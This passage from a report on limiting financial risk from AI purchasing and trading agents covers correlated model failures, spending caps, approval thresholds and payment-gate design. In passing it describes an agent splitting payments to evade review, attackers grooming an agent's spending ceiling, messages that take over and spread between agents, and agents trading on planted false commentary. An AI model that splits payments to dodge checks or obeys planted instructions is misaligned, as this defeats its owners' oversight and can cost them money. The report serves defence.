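| 256 agents on one model | $782 | about $200,000 |

The expected loss is $59 per agent. If the agents' losses are independent, high losses for some tend to be offset by low losses for others, so the requirement per agent falls towards $59 as the group grows.

With a shared model, it levels off well above that. The formula gives about 41% of the agents under attack at once on a 1-in-100 day. If attacks cause nearly all of the $59 expected loss, each attacked agent loses just under $2,000 on average. With 41% of agents attacked, the average loss across all agents is about $800, close to the simulated $782. Adding agents makes the share under attack more predictable but does not reduce it.

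Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give a formula for this kind of floor. They apply it to the actions of trading agents, but it works for losses too:

**Variance of the average loss = (1 − ρ) × σ² / N + ρ × σ²**

N is the number of agents, σ² is the variance of one agent's loss, and ρ is the average correlation between two agents' losses. The first term shrinks as N grows, but the second does not depend on N. If ρ is 0.5, a group of 20 agents has 52.5% of a single agent's variance and a group of 1,000 still has just over 50%, so the first 20 agents provide almost all the benefit of spreading the work.

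Nagaraj and Lee describe the failures of agents on one model as close to perfectly aligned, and conclude that a firm should give itself no credit for diversification. But in their simulation the requirement fell by 65% from $2,245 per agent, whereas perfectly aligned failures would have left it unchanged. A firm that followed their advice would hold nearly three times the simulated requirement. That may still be sensible, because nobody knows the right value of r.

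No single agent exceeded its risk limits when r rose from 0.55 to 0.80, because r affects only how often agents fail together. A firm that tests its agents one at a time will miss the risk of joint failures.

### How far current models make the same errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

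Newer models show the same tendency. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 maths problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%). The single-factor model, fitted to the correlations between pairs of models, predicted that they would all fail on 2.1%. Seventeen problems are not many, but the gap appeared again on harder maths and on programming tasks. The formula could therefore understate the chance that a whole group of agents fails.

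Chen attributes the gap to problems on which every model fails, and proves that pairwise correlations cannot show how common such problems are. Two groups of models could have the same pairwise correlations but very different chances of all failing together. A manager should therefore count joint failures directly where possible.

In the single-factor model, r is the correlation between the hidden variables behind the models' right and wrong answers, which was 0.78. Mistakenly using the correlation between the answers themselves, which was 0.53, would have given a predicted rate of 0.16% instead of 2.1%.

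The type of task also matters. At least one model correctly answered each of 79 multiple-choice science questions, but when Chen removed the answer options, every model failed on ten of them. Some models may have guessed correctly from the options. For a purchasing agent, writing its own orders is probably more like answering the open-ended questions.

Results vary a great deal between models too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured errors in forecasts, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured errors in judging which of two answers was better, and *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) measured deviations across 62 tasks. ("Frontier" models are the most capable ones, and anyone can download "open-weight" ones.)

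| Source | Models compared | Correlation of errors |
|---|---|---|
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini | 0.77 on average |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | Frontier models from different providers | 0.42 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | A frontier model and an open-weight model | 0.07 |
| *Response drift across frontier large language models* | Claude and Gemini | 0.12 |
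| *Response drift across frontier large language models* | A cluster of other models | 0.90 |

Human forecasters' errors typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3, according to *The Oracle's Fingerprint*.

Chen also reports that errors in repeated answers from a single model had a correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.42 between six different models of similar accuracy. The 0.80 figure is the most relevant here because the distributor's agents all run on the same model. But it comes from answers to the same questions, whereas the distributor's agents normally handle different orders. If a supplier sends one agent a misleading quote, the other 19 never see it. The agents face the same question when a shared price list is wrong, the provider changes the model, or an attacker sends them all the same message. Their failures may therefore be almost independent for months and then coincide on one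 day.

This evidence doesn't establish that r is 0.55, or any other value, for agents that buy packaging. Most of the tests counted wrong answers, and none measured losses from purchases. The distributor should calculate its joint loss for several values of r, including a high one, and rely on the $800,000 ceiling when deciding whether it could survive a shared failure.

### Exposure across firms that share a model

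If 100 firms each ran 20 agents like the distributor's on the same model, a single fault could cause the agents to commit up to $80 million in a day, while each firm would see only its own $800,000.

Many financial firms already depend on the same providers. In a Cambridge survey of financial firms, AI vendors and regulators, 76% of industry respondents relied on OpenAI, according to Global News' *Regulators lag banks in AI as Anthropic’s Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026). This figure overstates the overlap between agents, because a firm can rely on a provider without giving its model control of money. But European Central Bank research published in November 2026 found that firms can share a risk even when they use AI for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability*.

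Shared information can have a similar effect. Ross and colleagues simulated a market in which some traders were AI agents and the rest traded at random. With accurate information, more agents brought the price closer to the asset's true value. The researchers then gave every agent the same false commentary, which claimed the stated value was 25–30% too high. When agents made up the whole market, the average pricing error reached five to seven times the baseline. Only 42% of the orders from Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved the price in the right direction, down from 100% with neutral commentary. The commentary also told the agents to trade on the lower value, so the experiment partly tested whether they followed bad instructions, but each agent that believed the commentary still increased the error.

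Firms can also cause one another losses without sharing any software. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* describes how, in August 2007, forced sales by one or more large investment funds caused losses at other funds that held similar shares but had no formal connection to the sellers. In the paper's synthetic simulation of two agents with crowded trades, the risk of a joint drawdown, in which both lose heavily at once, rose from 39.2% to 79.3%. Agents may not always crowd together, however. Digital Watch's *European Central Bank examines systemic risks linked to AI-driven finance* describes simulations in which agents built on language models were less coordinated than agents trained by trial and error, though their behaviour was harder to predict.

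The overlap matters to insurers because one fault could produce claims from many customers. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) cites an executive at the insurance broker Aon who says insurers may be able to absorb a large loss from one client but cannot easily price a failure at an AI provider that affects many. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes the risk as low for now, or manageable through policy exclusions, but predicts that it will grow quickly. Exclusions leave the loss with the insurer's customers. The distributor should therefore check whether its policy excludes a fault in the AI provider's model, because that is the most likely way for all 20 agents to fail at once.

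A supervisor could add up exposures that no single firm can see, but it would need comparable information from every firm:

- the model and version behind each group of agents, including models inside services the firm buys
- the payment providers, banks and largest counterparties that the agents depend on
- the group's ceiling in money, and the time to stop it
- the open positions of trading agents, before and after netting

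Firms would have to use the same names for models and counterparties and report on the same date. Otherwise, a supervisor might not notice that ten firms had each prepaid $500,000 to different subsidiaries of one company. Nagaraj and Lee propose that each firm keep a register of its agents and the models, prompts and tools those agents share. These registers could supply much of this information if firms added the amounts of money involved.

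Few supervisors collect anything similar. In the Cambridge survey, only 24% of authorities gathered data on AI adoption, and 43% had no plans to start within two years, according to Global News. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reports that in October 2026, US bank regulators were asking banks what limits they place on agents, how they track agents' decisions and how they can shut agents down. Those answers would help a regulator assess each bank but would not show how much money across all the banks depends on one model.

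Financial supervisors also do not oversee ordinary companies such as the distributor. Banks, insurers and payment providers may see the overlap among those companies best, because they deal with many of them at once.

### Whether to use several models

The distributor could run ten of its agents on a second model. Suppose each model has a 1% daily chance of a fault that makes all its agents fail, and the two models fail independently. The table also shows what happens if the second model is twice as likely to fail:

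| | One model | Two equally reliable models | Second model twice as likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per day | $8,000 | $8,000 | $12,000 |
| Chance of any loss | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| Chance of losing $800,000 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| Expected shortfall at the 99% level | $800,000 | $404,000 | $408,000 |

A second model makes a total failure much rarer, but partial failures become more common. If the second model is less reliable than the first, the average loss rises. The distributor would have to test both models, monitor two providers for changes and keep staff who understand how each model fails. If it did this badly, it could lose the benefit of the second model.

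The gain also depends on finding a model that fails at different times, and buying from another provider may not be enough. Ross and colleagues tested seven models on 64 trading scenarios and found that more capable models behaved more alike, while sharing a provider made no significant difference. Averaging across any number of such models would still leave about half of one model's variance. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the frontier models shared few errors with the open-weight ones but were more accurate, so the most independent second model may be a weaker one.

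The distributor could test this before it pays for a second model. It could give both models the same 300 past purchases, including some difficult ones, and count how often both make a serious mistake on the same purchase. Even if that never happened, the joint failure rate could plausibly be as high as about 1%.

Having several models vote on each purchase often works poorly. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. Chen also found that voting usually did worse than the best member, because weaker models outvoted it. Combining models of similar accuracy beat repeated answers from the best one by about 2.7 percentage points on average.

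Running agents on different models can slow the spread of an attack. Nagaraj and Lee show that the spread depends critically on how many other agents each compromised agent compromises on average. If that number is 0.5, one compromised agent leads to about two in total, including itself, but above 1 the attack can spread through much of the group. Using different models lowers the number because a message that takes over one model may fail on another. Separating the agents' credentials and tools also lowers it.

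However, variety does not remove every common cause. Two models that read the same false price list can both overpay. Nagaraj and Lee also prove that agents on entirely different models can develop a shared risk if they respond to one another and respond more strongly under stress. Purchasing agents might do this if each treated the others' orders as a sign of a coming shortage.

*The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) considers a system with 21 portfolio-building agents and warns that a shared model could turn their apparent variety into "a single hidden bet". It recommends mixing several models with software that follows fixed rules. For the distributor, the fixed rules are probably the better place to start. A program that compares each order with current stock and the last price paid does not share the model's errors and doesn't need retesting when a provider updates a model. Combined with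 a cap on the group's total spending, it would limit the damage from a shared failure, whichever model caused it.

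## Choosing limits on delegated authority

The distributor's 20 purchasing agents can together commit $800,000 in a day. Suppose the directors decide that the company could lose at most $400,000 through these agents and still pay its staff and suppliers on time. The manager then has to translate that $400,000 into limits that the payment and ordering systems can apply to each transaction.

The $400,000 should cap gross commitments, before any refund or resale. In the earlier packaging example, an agent committed $40,000 and the company finally lost $9,500. If every failure ended that well, the agents could safely commit almost $1.7 million. But a payment to a fraudster may leave nothing to recover, in which case the company could lose the whole $1.7 million. If cancellation charges could add 5%, the cap would have to be about $380,000. (The figures below leave fees out.)

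### What each type of limit stops

| Limit | Example for the distributor | Failure it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction | $5,000 a payment | One very large payment | Many small payments |
| Period | $25,000 of payments in 24 hours | A loop of small payments | A steady loss over several weeks |
| Counterparty | $100,000 of advance payments to any one supplier group | A heavy loss when one supplier fails | Useless purchases from many suppliers |
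| Purpose | Packaging and office supplies only | Payments for unrelated things | Too much packaging |
| Open obligation | $15,000 of unpaid orders | Debts that build up without any payment | Payments in advance |
| Duration | Authority ends after 30 days | An agent that keeps buying after everyone has forgotten it | Anything the agent does in those 30 days |

*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording most of these limits in each grant of authority to an agent, along with the amount above which a person must give approval. Its authors all work for ChainIT, which sells a system of this kind.

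A limit on the size of each transaction does little to cap total exposure. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) gives the example of a faulty trading program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. Each order is worth only $6,000, but in two minutes the program would send 120,000 of them, worth $720 million.

Limits on an order's total value can also miss an error in price. In another of the SEC's examples, someone who wants 2,000 shares at $2 enters an order for 2 shares at $2,000. Both orders total $4,000, so a $5,000 limit would allow either. An agent ordering boxes could make the same mistake, so the ordering system should also reject prices far from the last one paid.

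The limit on open obligations should count the full value of a multi-year contract. If an agent signs a three-year software contract at $400 a month, the company owes $14,400, but the payment system checks only $400 at a time. Some commitments, such as the exclusivity terms that Thoughtworks mentions, have no price to count, so the manager should bar agents from accepting them.

For the treasury agent, the manager has to limit open positions. Suppose the directors accept a further loss of $200,000 on currency trades, and the manager assumes that the euro will move by no more than 10% before staff can close the agent's positions. The agent may then hold a net position of up to $2 million, half its current $4 million. The loss could still exceed $200,000, because the 10% figure is an estimate. To set a hard ceiling, the company could restrict the agent to buying options and cap its total spending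 on them at $200,000.

### One shared cap or 20 smaller ceilings

The manager can reduce the purchasing agents' total to $400,000 by cutting every agent's ceiling from $40,000 to $20,000. Alternatively, the manager can keep each agent's ceiling at $40,000 and cap the group's total at $400,000.

| | $20,000 for each agent | $40,000 for each agent, with a shared $400,000 cap |
|---|---|---|
| Most the group can commit | $400,000 | $400,000 |
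| Most one faulty agent can commit | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Three agents need $35,000 and 17 need $10,000 | $45,000 of purchases blocked | Nothing blocked |
| Eight agents fail and spend all they can | They commit $160,000, and each of the other 12 still has $20,000 | They commit $320,000, and the other 12 share $80,000 |

On the busy day in the third row, the agents need only $275,000 between them, yet the smaller ceilings block $45,000 of useful purchases. The shared cap lets busy agents spend what others do not need, but faulty agents can spend it too. In the last row, the 12 healthy agents have less than $7,000 each on average and might be unable to order stock the warehouse needs. The $40,000 ceilings at least prevent one agent from using the whole $400,000.

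Expected losses can differ even though the group's ceiling is the same. Suppose again that each agent has a 1% chance per day of wrongly using its full ceiling. If the agents fail independently, the expected loss is $4,000 a day with the smaller ceilings and about $8,000 with the shared cap. If one fault makes all 20 fail together, the expected loss is $4,000 a day under either arrangement, because the group cannot commit more than $400,000.

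A compromise is to guarantee each agent $10,000 and put the remaining $200,000 in a pool, from which any agent can draw up to $30,000. This would block nothing on the busy day. Faulty agents could still empty the pool, but every other agent would have its $10,000.

A shared cap requires one system that keeps a current total for the whole group. In the SEC's example, a broker without such a system may split a customer's $1,000,000 limit into fixed limits of $200,000 at each of five exchanges. It cannot move an unused amount from one exchange to another, because it has to assume that the customer has reached the limit at all the others. If the distributor relied on its 50 suppliers to enforce the $400,000 cap, it would likewise have to give each of them a fixed limit of $8,000.

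Even a single system can fail if two agents make requests at the same moment. Blackburn and colleagues point out that the system may check both requests against the same balance and approve both. The system must therefore reserve the money for one request before it considers the next.

Agents may also pass their authority on to other agents. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes a budget that includes ceilings on cumulative reach, irreversible effects and the number of times authority can be passed on. These ceilings can only shrink as authority is passed on, and the agent cannot renegotiate them. But smaller ceilings do not limit the total if each new agent has its own. A purchasing agent with $40,000 could give three others $30,000 each, and together they could commit $90,000, so all three should draw on the original $40,000.

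### When a limit resets

A calendar-day limit of $25,000 can let $50,000 through around midnight, but a rolling limit counts all payments in the previous 24 hours:

| Time | Payments attempted | Calendar-day limit | Rolling 24-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before midnight | $25,000 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Just after midnight | $25,000 | Allowed | Blocked |
| Total paid | | $50,000 | $25,000 |

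If the agent runs all weekend, a rolling 24-hour limit allows the same total as a calendar-day limit. Over 54 hours, the agent could pay $25,000 at the start, again after 24 hours and again after 48, for a total of $75,000. A shared cap of $400,000 in any 24 hours would allow $1.2 million over the weekend. To keep the loss within a single limit, the limit's period must be longer than the time it takes to stop the agent.

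The manager could set the cap at $400,000 in any 72 hours. But that averages $133,000 a day, less than half of what the agents need on a busy day. It may be better to reset the cap only after an employee has checked the agents' purchases. The agents could then commit up to $400,000 each working day, but no more than $400,000 over a weekend. If nobody did the check on Monday, the agents would stop buying once they reached the cap. The check has to be thorough enough to find a fault, because an employee who missed one and reset the cap would let the agents commit another $400,000.

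A second limit over a longer period restricts steady losses. With a limit of $60,000 in any seven days, for example, an agent whose losses nobody noticed for 91 days could pay out at most $780,000 instead of emptying the $2 million account.

### When a person should approve a payment

An approval threshold is the amount above which a person must check a payment before it goes out. Suppose a review costs $6 in staff time and catches 80% of bad payments. If 0.2% of payments are bad and the company loses the full amount of each, a review saves on average 0.002 × 0.8, or 0.16%, of the payment. It is worth doing if this saving exceeds $6:

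**Threshold = $6 / (0.002 × 0.8) = $3,750**

The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None | $3,750 |
| 2% of payments are bad, as might happen with new suppliers | $375 |
| The company recovers half of each bad payment | $7,500 |
| Reviewers wrongly hold up 1% of good payments, at a cost of $200 each | About $5,000 |

A threshold of $7,500 is above the $5,000 payment limit, so in that case review would never be worthwhile.

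Thoughtworks argues that approving every purchase would remove the value of using an agent, and that controls should depend on whether an action is reversible, how much it is worth and how uncertain it is. It would require extra checks for new suppliers and unusual changes in buying, and perhaps human approval for irreversible actions of any size. The formula supports most of this advice, since new suppliers raise the error rate and irreversible payments raise the share lost. But under the formula, a $6 review of an irreversible $20 payment is worth its cost only if the payment is very likely to be bad.

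An agent can avoid the review threshold by splitting a $4,500 payment to a supplier, which would go to a reviewer, into three payments of $1,500, which would not. It may do this only because it has found that small orders go through faster, without intending to evade review. The payment system can prevent this by applying the threshold to the total that the agents pay one supplier group in, say, a week. A fraudster who controls several apparently unrelated suppliers could still keep the payments to each one below the threshold, so the company also needs the cumulative limit.

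The threshold can also fail if there are too many payments to review. At six minutes each, one employee can review 80 payments in an eight-hour day, but the 20 agents could send 120 payments above $3,750 in a day without breaking their own limits. To review them all, the employee could spend only four minutes on each. Each review would then cost $4, but if the employee caught only 40% of bad payments, the threshold would rise to $5,000. Since no payment can exceed $5,000, no review would save more than it cost.

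Reviewers may also lose concentration when 499 of every 500 payments are sound. If the queue is full, payments should wait. Even a careful reviewer in this example misses one bad payment in five, so the manager cannot count approval as part of the hard ceiling.

### Bounded action authority

*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* combines several of these limits in a proposal called "bounded action authority". It is meant for agents that deal with customers, for example by approving refunds or changing credit limits. An agent may act without approval only if:

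**Value of the action ≤ κ**

**Total value of its actions in a rolling period ≤ K**

Here κ is the ceiling for one action and K is the cumulative ceiling. An action above κ goes to a person, because refusing it automatically could also harm the customer. An agent that exceeds K cannot act alone again until someone has reviewed it.

The ceilings apply no matter how confident the agent is, because it can confidently misread an ambiguous request. Agents that act with less human involvement get lower ceilings. The paper also recommends that people outside the agent's development team set and review the ceilings, so that those who want the agent to perform well are not the only ones deciding how much money it controls.

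If several agents share a model or a system for carrying out actions, the paper says that firms should also monitor their combined total. It gives no formula for this, and monitoring alone does not cap anything. With κ at $5,000 and K at $25,000 a day, the distributor's 20 agents could pay $500,000 in a day without any of them exceeding a ceiling. The distributor would have to add a third condition:

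**Total payments and new orders of all agents in the period ≤ $400,000**

The system should check all three conditions before each action. If it detected a breach of K only afterwards, each agent could overshoot by one payment of up to $5,000, for a total of up to $100,000 across the group.

A firm might start an agent with a low ceiling and raise it as the agent builds a good record. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) finds that this can reduce expected exposure, but that the security limit against an attacker is generally the highest ceiling the agent can reach. An attacker who controlled the agent could have it make small, correct purchases until the ceiling rose. The exception is when the increase depends on something the agent cannot produce itself, such as an employee's signature. If the distributor raised a new agent's ceiling automatically from $5,000 to $40,000, the manager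 should count $40,000 as the limit from the first day.

### Two precedents from finance

Financial regulators already require cumulative limits on fast, automated transactions. SEC Rule 15c3-5 applies to brokers with direct access to US exchanges, including those that let customers trade through them. The broker must set a credit limit for each customer and a capital limit for its own trading. Its systems must reject orders that would exceed these limits, along with apparent duplicates and orders with implausible prices or sizes. The rule was in force when Knight Capital's router failed in 2012.

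The US central bank, the Federal Reserve, uses a different method for the credit it gives banks during the day. It lets a healthy bank's account fall below zero, up to a net debit cap if the bank has pledged no collateral. The Federal Reserve (2022) defines the cap as:

**Net debit cap = cap multiple × capital measure**

The Federal Reserve's *Maximum daylight overdraft capacity*, a text of the policy from February 2023, sets multiples from zero for weak banks to 2.25 for the highest category. A bank with $1 billion of capital and the "average" multiple of 1.125 could therefore owe $1.125 billion during the day. (A later version took effect in July 2023, and the Financial Services Forum's *Joint Trades Comment on Payment Account Framework* refers to further revisions proposed in May 2026.)

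| | Rule 15c3-5 | Net debit caps |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the limit | The broker's assessment of each customer, or of its own capital | The bank's capital and its category |
| What counts | Orders sent, including those not yet carried out | The negative balance, after incoming payments |
| Time of the check | Before the order reaches the exchange | Usually afterwards |
| Response to a breach | The system rejects the order | The Federal Reserve may contact the bank, demand collateral or cut the cap |

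An agent needs the kind of check that Rule 15c3-5 requires, made before a transaction goes through. The Federal Reserve measures banks' overdrafts minute by minute, but generally only after the fact. That can work for supervised banks, which have staff who respond to a warning, but a faulty agent may ignore one. For banks that pose too much risk, the Federal Reserve monitors their accounts in real time and can reject or delay payments.

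The distributor should also follow the SEC in counting orders as soon as agents send them. The SEC allows brokers to discount orders that are unlikely to go through, provided they keep checking that their models are accurate. That makes sense for trading strategies in which most orders never lead to a trade. But a supplier may accept every order an agent sends, so the distributor should count each one in full.

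The Federal Reserve's cap applies to the net balance, so incoming payments increase the amount that can be paid out. If the distributor's $400,000 cap worked this way, agents could spend $500,000 on a day when customers paid in $100,000. A cap on gross spending would limit agents to $400,000 regardless of how much customers paid in.

Linking a limit to capital is useful because it shows how much of a loss the firm could absorb. If the distributor has $3 million of capital, its $400,000 cap is about 13% of that capital. But the distributor should not copy the Federal Reserve's multiples, because those limit credit that the Federal Reserve expects back by the end of the day, whereas the distributor may never recover what its agents spend.

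The Federal Reserve also limits most transfers of securities to $50 million each, partly to encourage dealers to deliver large trades in parts. But in purchasing, splitting a large order would let an agent avoid review.

### What tight limits cost

Around 2001, the Federal Reserve found that a few healthy banks regularly came up against their net debit caps. These banks delayed payments and sometimes turned away business. The Federal Reserve responded by letting banks with the larger caps pledge collateral in return for a higher limit.

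The distributor can estimate this cost for its own limits. On the busy day, ceilings of $20,000 per agent block $45,000 of useful purchases. If the distributor loses a 15% profit margin on those purchases, the ceilings cost it $6,750 that day. If such a day comes once every 20 working days, the average cost is about $340 a day. When agents fail independently, the smaller ceilings save more than this only if each agent fails more often than about once in 1,200 working days. When all the agents fail together, the smaller ceilings save nothing compared with the shared cap.

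A lower approval threshold means people have to review more payments. Suppose the agents make 30 payments a day above $3,750 and another 60 between $1,000 and $3,750, with those 60 averaging $1,800. Lowering the threshold from $3,750 to $1,000 would add $360 a day in review costs but prevent only about $173 of losses. It would also bring the total to 90 reviews a day, more than one employee can do properly.

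Staff can avoid some blocked purchases if they know a limit is close. The SEC suggests early-warning alerts for brokers, and the distributor could similarly alert the manager when the group reaches $320,000. The manager would then have time to hold back less urgent orders.

When a limit blocks a genuine purchase, someone will ask to raise it. If the agents share a cap, the manager can raise one agent's limit for a single order and leave the group's $400,000 cap unchanged. The increase should expire automatically, because otherwise an exception made for one order could permanently raise the amount that agent can lose.

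## Enforcing limits and testing that they hold

The distributor has capped its purchasing agents at $400,000 in total, and an employee must check their purchases before the cap resets. The cap protects the company only if a system blocks any payment or order that would exceed it. Knight Capital's account limit could not block orders because the firm had never connected it to the system that sent them.

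### Why the check sits outside the agent

An agent that enforces its own limits can add up its spending wrongly, lose its record of earlier payments after a restart, or follow an attacker's instructions. Filtering the agent's output doesn't solve these problems because, as Sharma and Shah (2026) point out in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, the agent may already have acted by the time the filter runs.

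The check therefore belongs at the last step before money moves or a debt arises. For a payment, that step happens in the software that holds the bank credentials. For an unpaid order, it happens in the ordering system, and for a forward contract, in the trading system.

This works only if the agent has no other way to make payments. *AESP* (Wang, 2026) describes a protocol for agents that pay in cryptocurrency. A separate program holds the keys that sign payments, and the agent can ask for a signature but cannot reach the keys. The program reads the amount and recipient from the payment itself, so if an agent describes a $5,000 payment as $500, the program still checks $5,000 against the limits. It also stores the limits and running totals where the agent cannot change them. Wang acknowledges that an agent with direct access to the keys could bypass all of these controls. Similarly, if one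 of the distributor's agents could log in to the bank's website, it could bypass the limits in the payment software.

The distributor can build the same arrangement with a payment gate, a program that holds the company's payment credentials and controls their use. Blackburn and colleagues note that not all existing bank and card systems accept the signed permissions that agents carry, so the gate can check the permission itself and then send the bank an ordinary payment instruction.

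The gate also needs an upper bound on an action's cost before allowing it. An invoice states its price, but a cloud service that bills by use may not. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, conclude that no hard limit is possible if a provider can charge more than the agreed maximum. They cite an earlier system that checks the budget between actions, so a single action can overspend before anyone knows its price. For services that bill by use, the distributor should prepay or have the provider enforce a cap.

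### One payment from start to finish

Suppose the purchasing agents have used $310,000 of the cap, and one of them wants to pay $4,800 for cartons. The steps below largely follow Provable Authority, the design by Blackburn and colleagues:

1. The agent sends the gate the supplier's name, bank account, amount and invoice number, with a signed permission to buy packaging.
2. The gate verifies the signature, confirms that the permission is still in force, and checks the payment against the limits on purpose, supplier and size.
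3. The gate checks that the payment fits within the agent's daily limit and the group's cap. In the same step it reserves $4,830, which covers the payment and a bank fee of up to $30.
4. A person reviews the payment because it exceeds the $3,750 threshold. The approval covers only the details on the screen, so it lapses if the supplier's bank account changes.
5. The gate checks the permission again and sends the payment to the bank with a unique reference number.
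6. The bank confirms the payment and charges a $10 fee. The gate records $4,810 as spent and releases the other $20.
7. The company later compares the gate's ledger with the bank's records.

| Stage | Available | Reserved | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the request | $90,000 | $0 | $310,000 |
| After the reservation | $85,170 | $4,830 | $310,000 |
| After the bank confirms | $85,190 | $0 | $314,810 |
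| If the bank rejects the payment instead | $90,000 | $0 | $310,000 |

Each row adds up to $400,000.

The gate has to reserve the money before the review starts, or another agent could spend it in the meantime. If the reviewer refuses the payment or never answers, the gate releases the reservation. In AESP, a review request expires after 30 minutes by default.

### A ceiling on each permission is not a running balance

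A permission can state a maximum without recording how much the agent has already spent. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) describes the Agent Identity Protocol, in which agents pass signed permissions to one another. An agent can pass on a narrower permission than its own but not a wider one, and anyone can verify the chain of signatures. The budget in each permission is a ceiling for that permission alone. The protocol does not add up past spending, which Prakash leaves to the software that runs the agents.

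Suppose an agent with a budget of 50 cents gives each of ten helper agents permission to spend 50 cents. None of these permissions exceeds the agent's own budget, so all ten are valid, and together the helpers can spend $5. The protocol also limits how many times agents can pass a permission down a chain, but that doesn't help because all ten helpers are one step from the same agent.

Prakash ran 600 simulated attacks of six kinds, including forged permissions, expired permissions and attempts to widen a permission, and the protocol rejected all of them. The results are good evidence that the protocol can check whether a permission is genuine. They don't show whether it can check that any money is left to spend, because none of the attacks tried to overspend through many valid permissions.

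AESP keeps a running total. It sets aside each helper's limit from the parent agent's remaining budget and also debits every helper's payment from that budget. A parent with 50 cents could therefore give one helper the full amount or ten helpers five cents each.

Zhu and Wang move budget from a parent agent to its helpers, so that each dollar belongs to only one agent at a time. Their method also covers how the parent counts leftover money when helpers finish. If two helpers draw on the same $200 and each reports $200 left, the parent must not conclude that it has $400. The drawback of exclusive shares is that other agents can't use a helper's unspent money until the helper returns it.

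Even a system with running totals can give an agent more authority than the manager intended. AESP approves a payment if any one of the agent's policies allows it. If a manager adds a policy with a $1,000 limit but leaves an old one with a $5,000 limit in force, the agent can still pay $5,000. To tighten a limit, the manager has to withdraw the old policy.

### When several agents spend at once

Suppose the agents have used $390,000 of their $400,000 cap. Four agents read the remaining balance of $10,000 at the same moment. Each then pays $5,000, which takes the total to $410,000. If all 20 agents did this, the total could reach $490,000.

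The error arises because the system reads the balance in one step and updates it in another, and other requests can slip in between. An atomic reservation checks the balance and records the new commitment in a single step that no other request can interrupt:

| Request for $5,000 | Balance at the check | Result | Total committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | $10,000 | Reserved | $395,000 |
| Agent 2 | $5,000 | Reserved | $400,000 |
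| Agent 3 | $0 | Refused | $400,000 |
| Agent 4 | $0 | Refused | $400,000 |

Provable Authority and AESP both work this way.

The problem returns if the company runs two copies of the gate and the connection between them fails. Each copy may then approve spending the same last $5,000. When the connection comes back, the copies could merge their records into a final balance of zero, which looks correct even though the agents have spent $10,000.

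Zhu and Wang prove that no software can rule out overspending if two disconnected copies of the gate must both stay able to spend the same money. The company has to divide the money beforehand or refuse some payments during the outage. The distributor could use the compromise already in its limits, which guarantee each agent $10,000 and put $200,000 in a shared pool. During an outage, agents could still spend what was left of their guaranteed amounts, provided only one copy of the gate controlled each amount. Neither copy would approve payments from the pool.

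### When the confirmation never arrives

Suppose $10,000 of the cap is left and an agent pays $5,000. The bank makes the payment, but the connection fails before the confirmation reaches the gate. If the gate treats the payment as failed, it adds the $5,000 back to the remaining balance. Two other agents then pay $5,000 each. The three payments exceed the cap by $5,000, although each one passed the check.

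Waiting longer before releasing the money doesn't solve this, because the gate cannot tell a failed payment from a slow one. Zhu and Wang keep the amount charged against the budget until one of three things happens:

- The bank confirms the payment.
- The bank proves that it did not accept the payment and never will.
- The company writes the amount off, so that no agent can use that part of the budget again.

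A reply that the bank has not yet made the payment is not enough, because the instruction may still be waiting in a queue.

Their ledger therefore needs more categories than the three in the carton example. At every moment, these amounts must add up to the original budget:

**Available + in transit between agents + reserved + sent but unresolved + spent + written off = budget**

The gate must save the reservation before it sends the payment. If it crashes between the two steps, some of the budget stays reserved until someone corrects it. If it sent the payment first and then crashed, the payment could be missing from the company's ledger.

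Retries need the same caution. Blackburn and colleagues treat a timeout as an unknown result, so the gate must check the original reference number with the bank before it submits anything new. A retry under a new reference could make a second payment. A refund would help the company recover, but the agents would still have exceeded the cap until it arrived.

How well this works depends on the recipient. If a bank can look up a payment by reference and will not process the same reference twice, the gate can resolve most uncertain cases. If a recipient issues receipts but might treat a repeated request as a new one, the company may have to write off some of the budget. If the only evidence is the agent's own report, the ledger can balance and still misstate what the agent spent.

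This caution can block needed purchases. Five unresolved payments of $5,000 each would make $25,000 of the cap unavailable, perhaps on a day when the warehouse needs stock. Staff will want to release the money by hand, so the company should require evidence from the bank before anyone does.

### How strong the evidence is

| | AESP | Provable Authority | Fault-tolerant budget conservation (Zhu and Wang) |
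|---|---|---|---|
| Shared budgets | Helpers' payments also reduce the parent's budget | One ledger reserves amounts against each agent's limits | Budget moves from parent to child |
| Lost confirmation | The amount counts as spent once the program has signed the payment | The gate queries the recipient before any new attempt | The amount stays charged until evidence settles it |
| Evidence | 208 software tests | Worked examples | Proofs, and tests on a small prototype |

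Zhu and Wang offer the strongest evidence. They prove that settled payments plus the maximum cost of unresolved ones cannot exceed the budget. The proof needs four conditions, and they show how the budget fails without each one:

- Each dollar of budget has one owner. Otherwise two agents could spend it.
- One reservation covers one payment. Otherwise the recipient could pay twice while the ledger showed a single debit.
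- The recorded charge is complete. Otherwise a fee could push real spending above the ledger's total.
- An old permission stops working before anyone reissues its money. Otherwise the old and new holders could both spend it.

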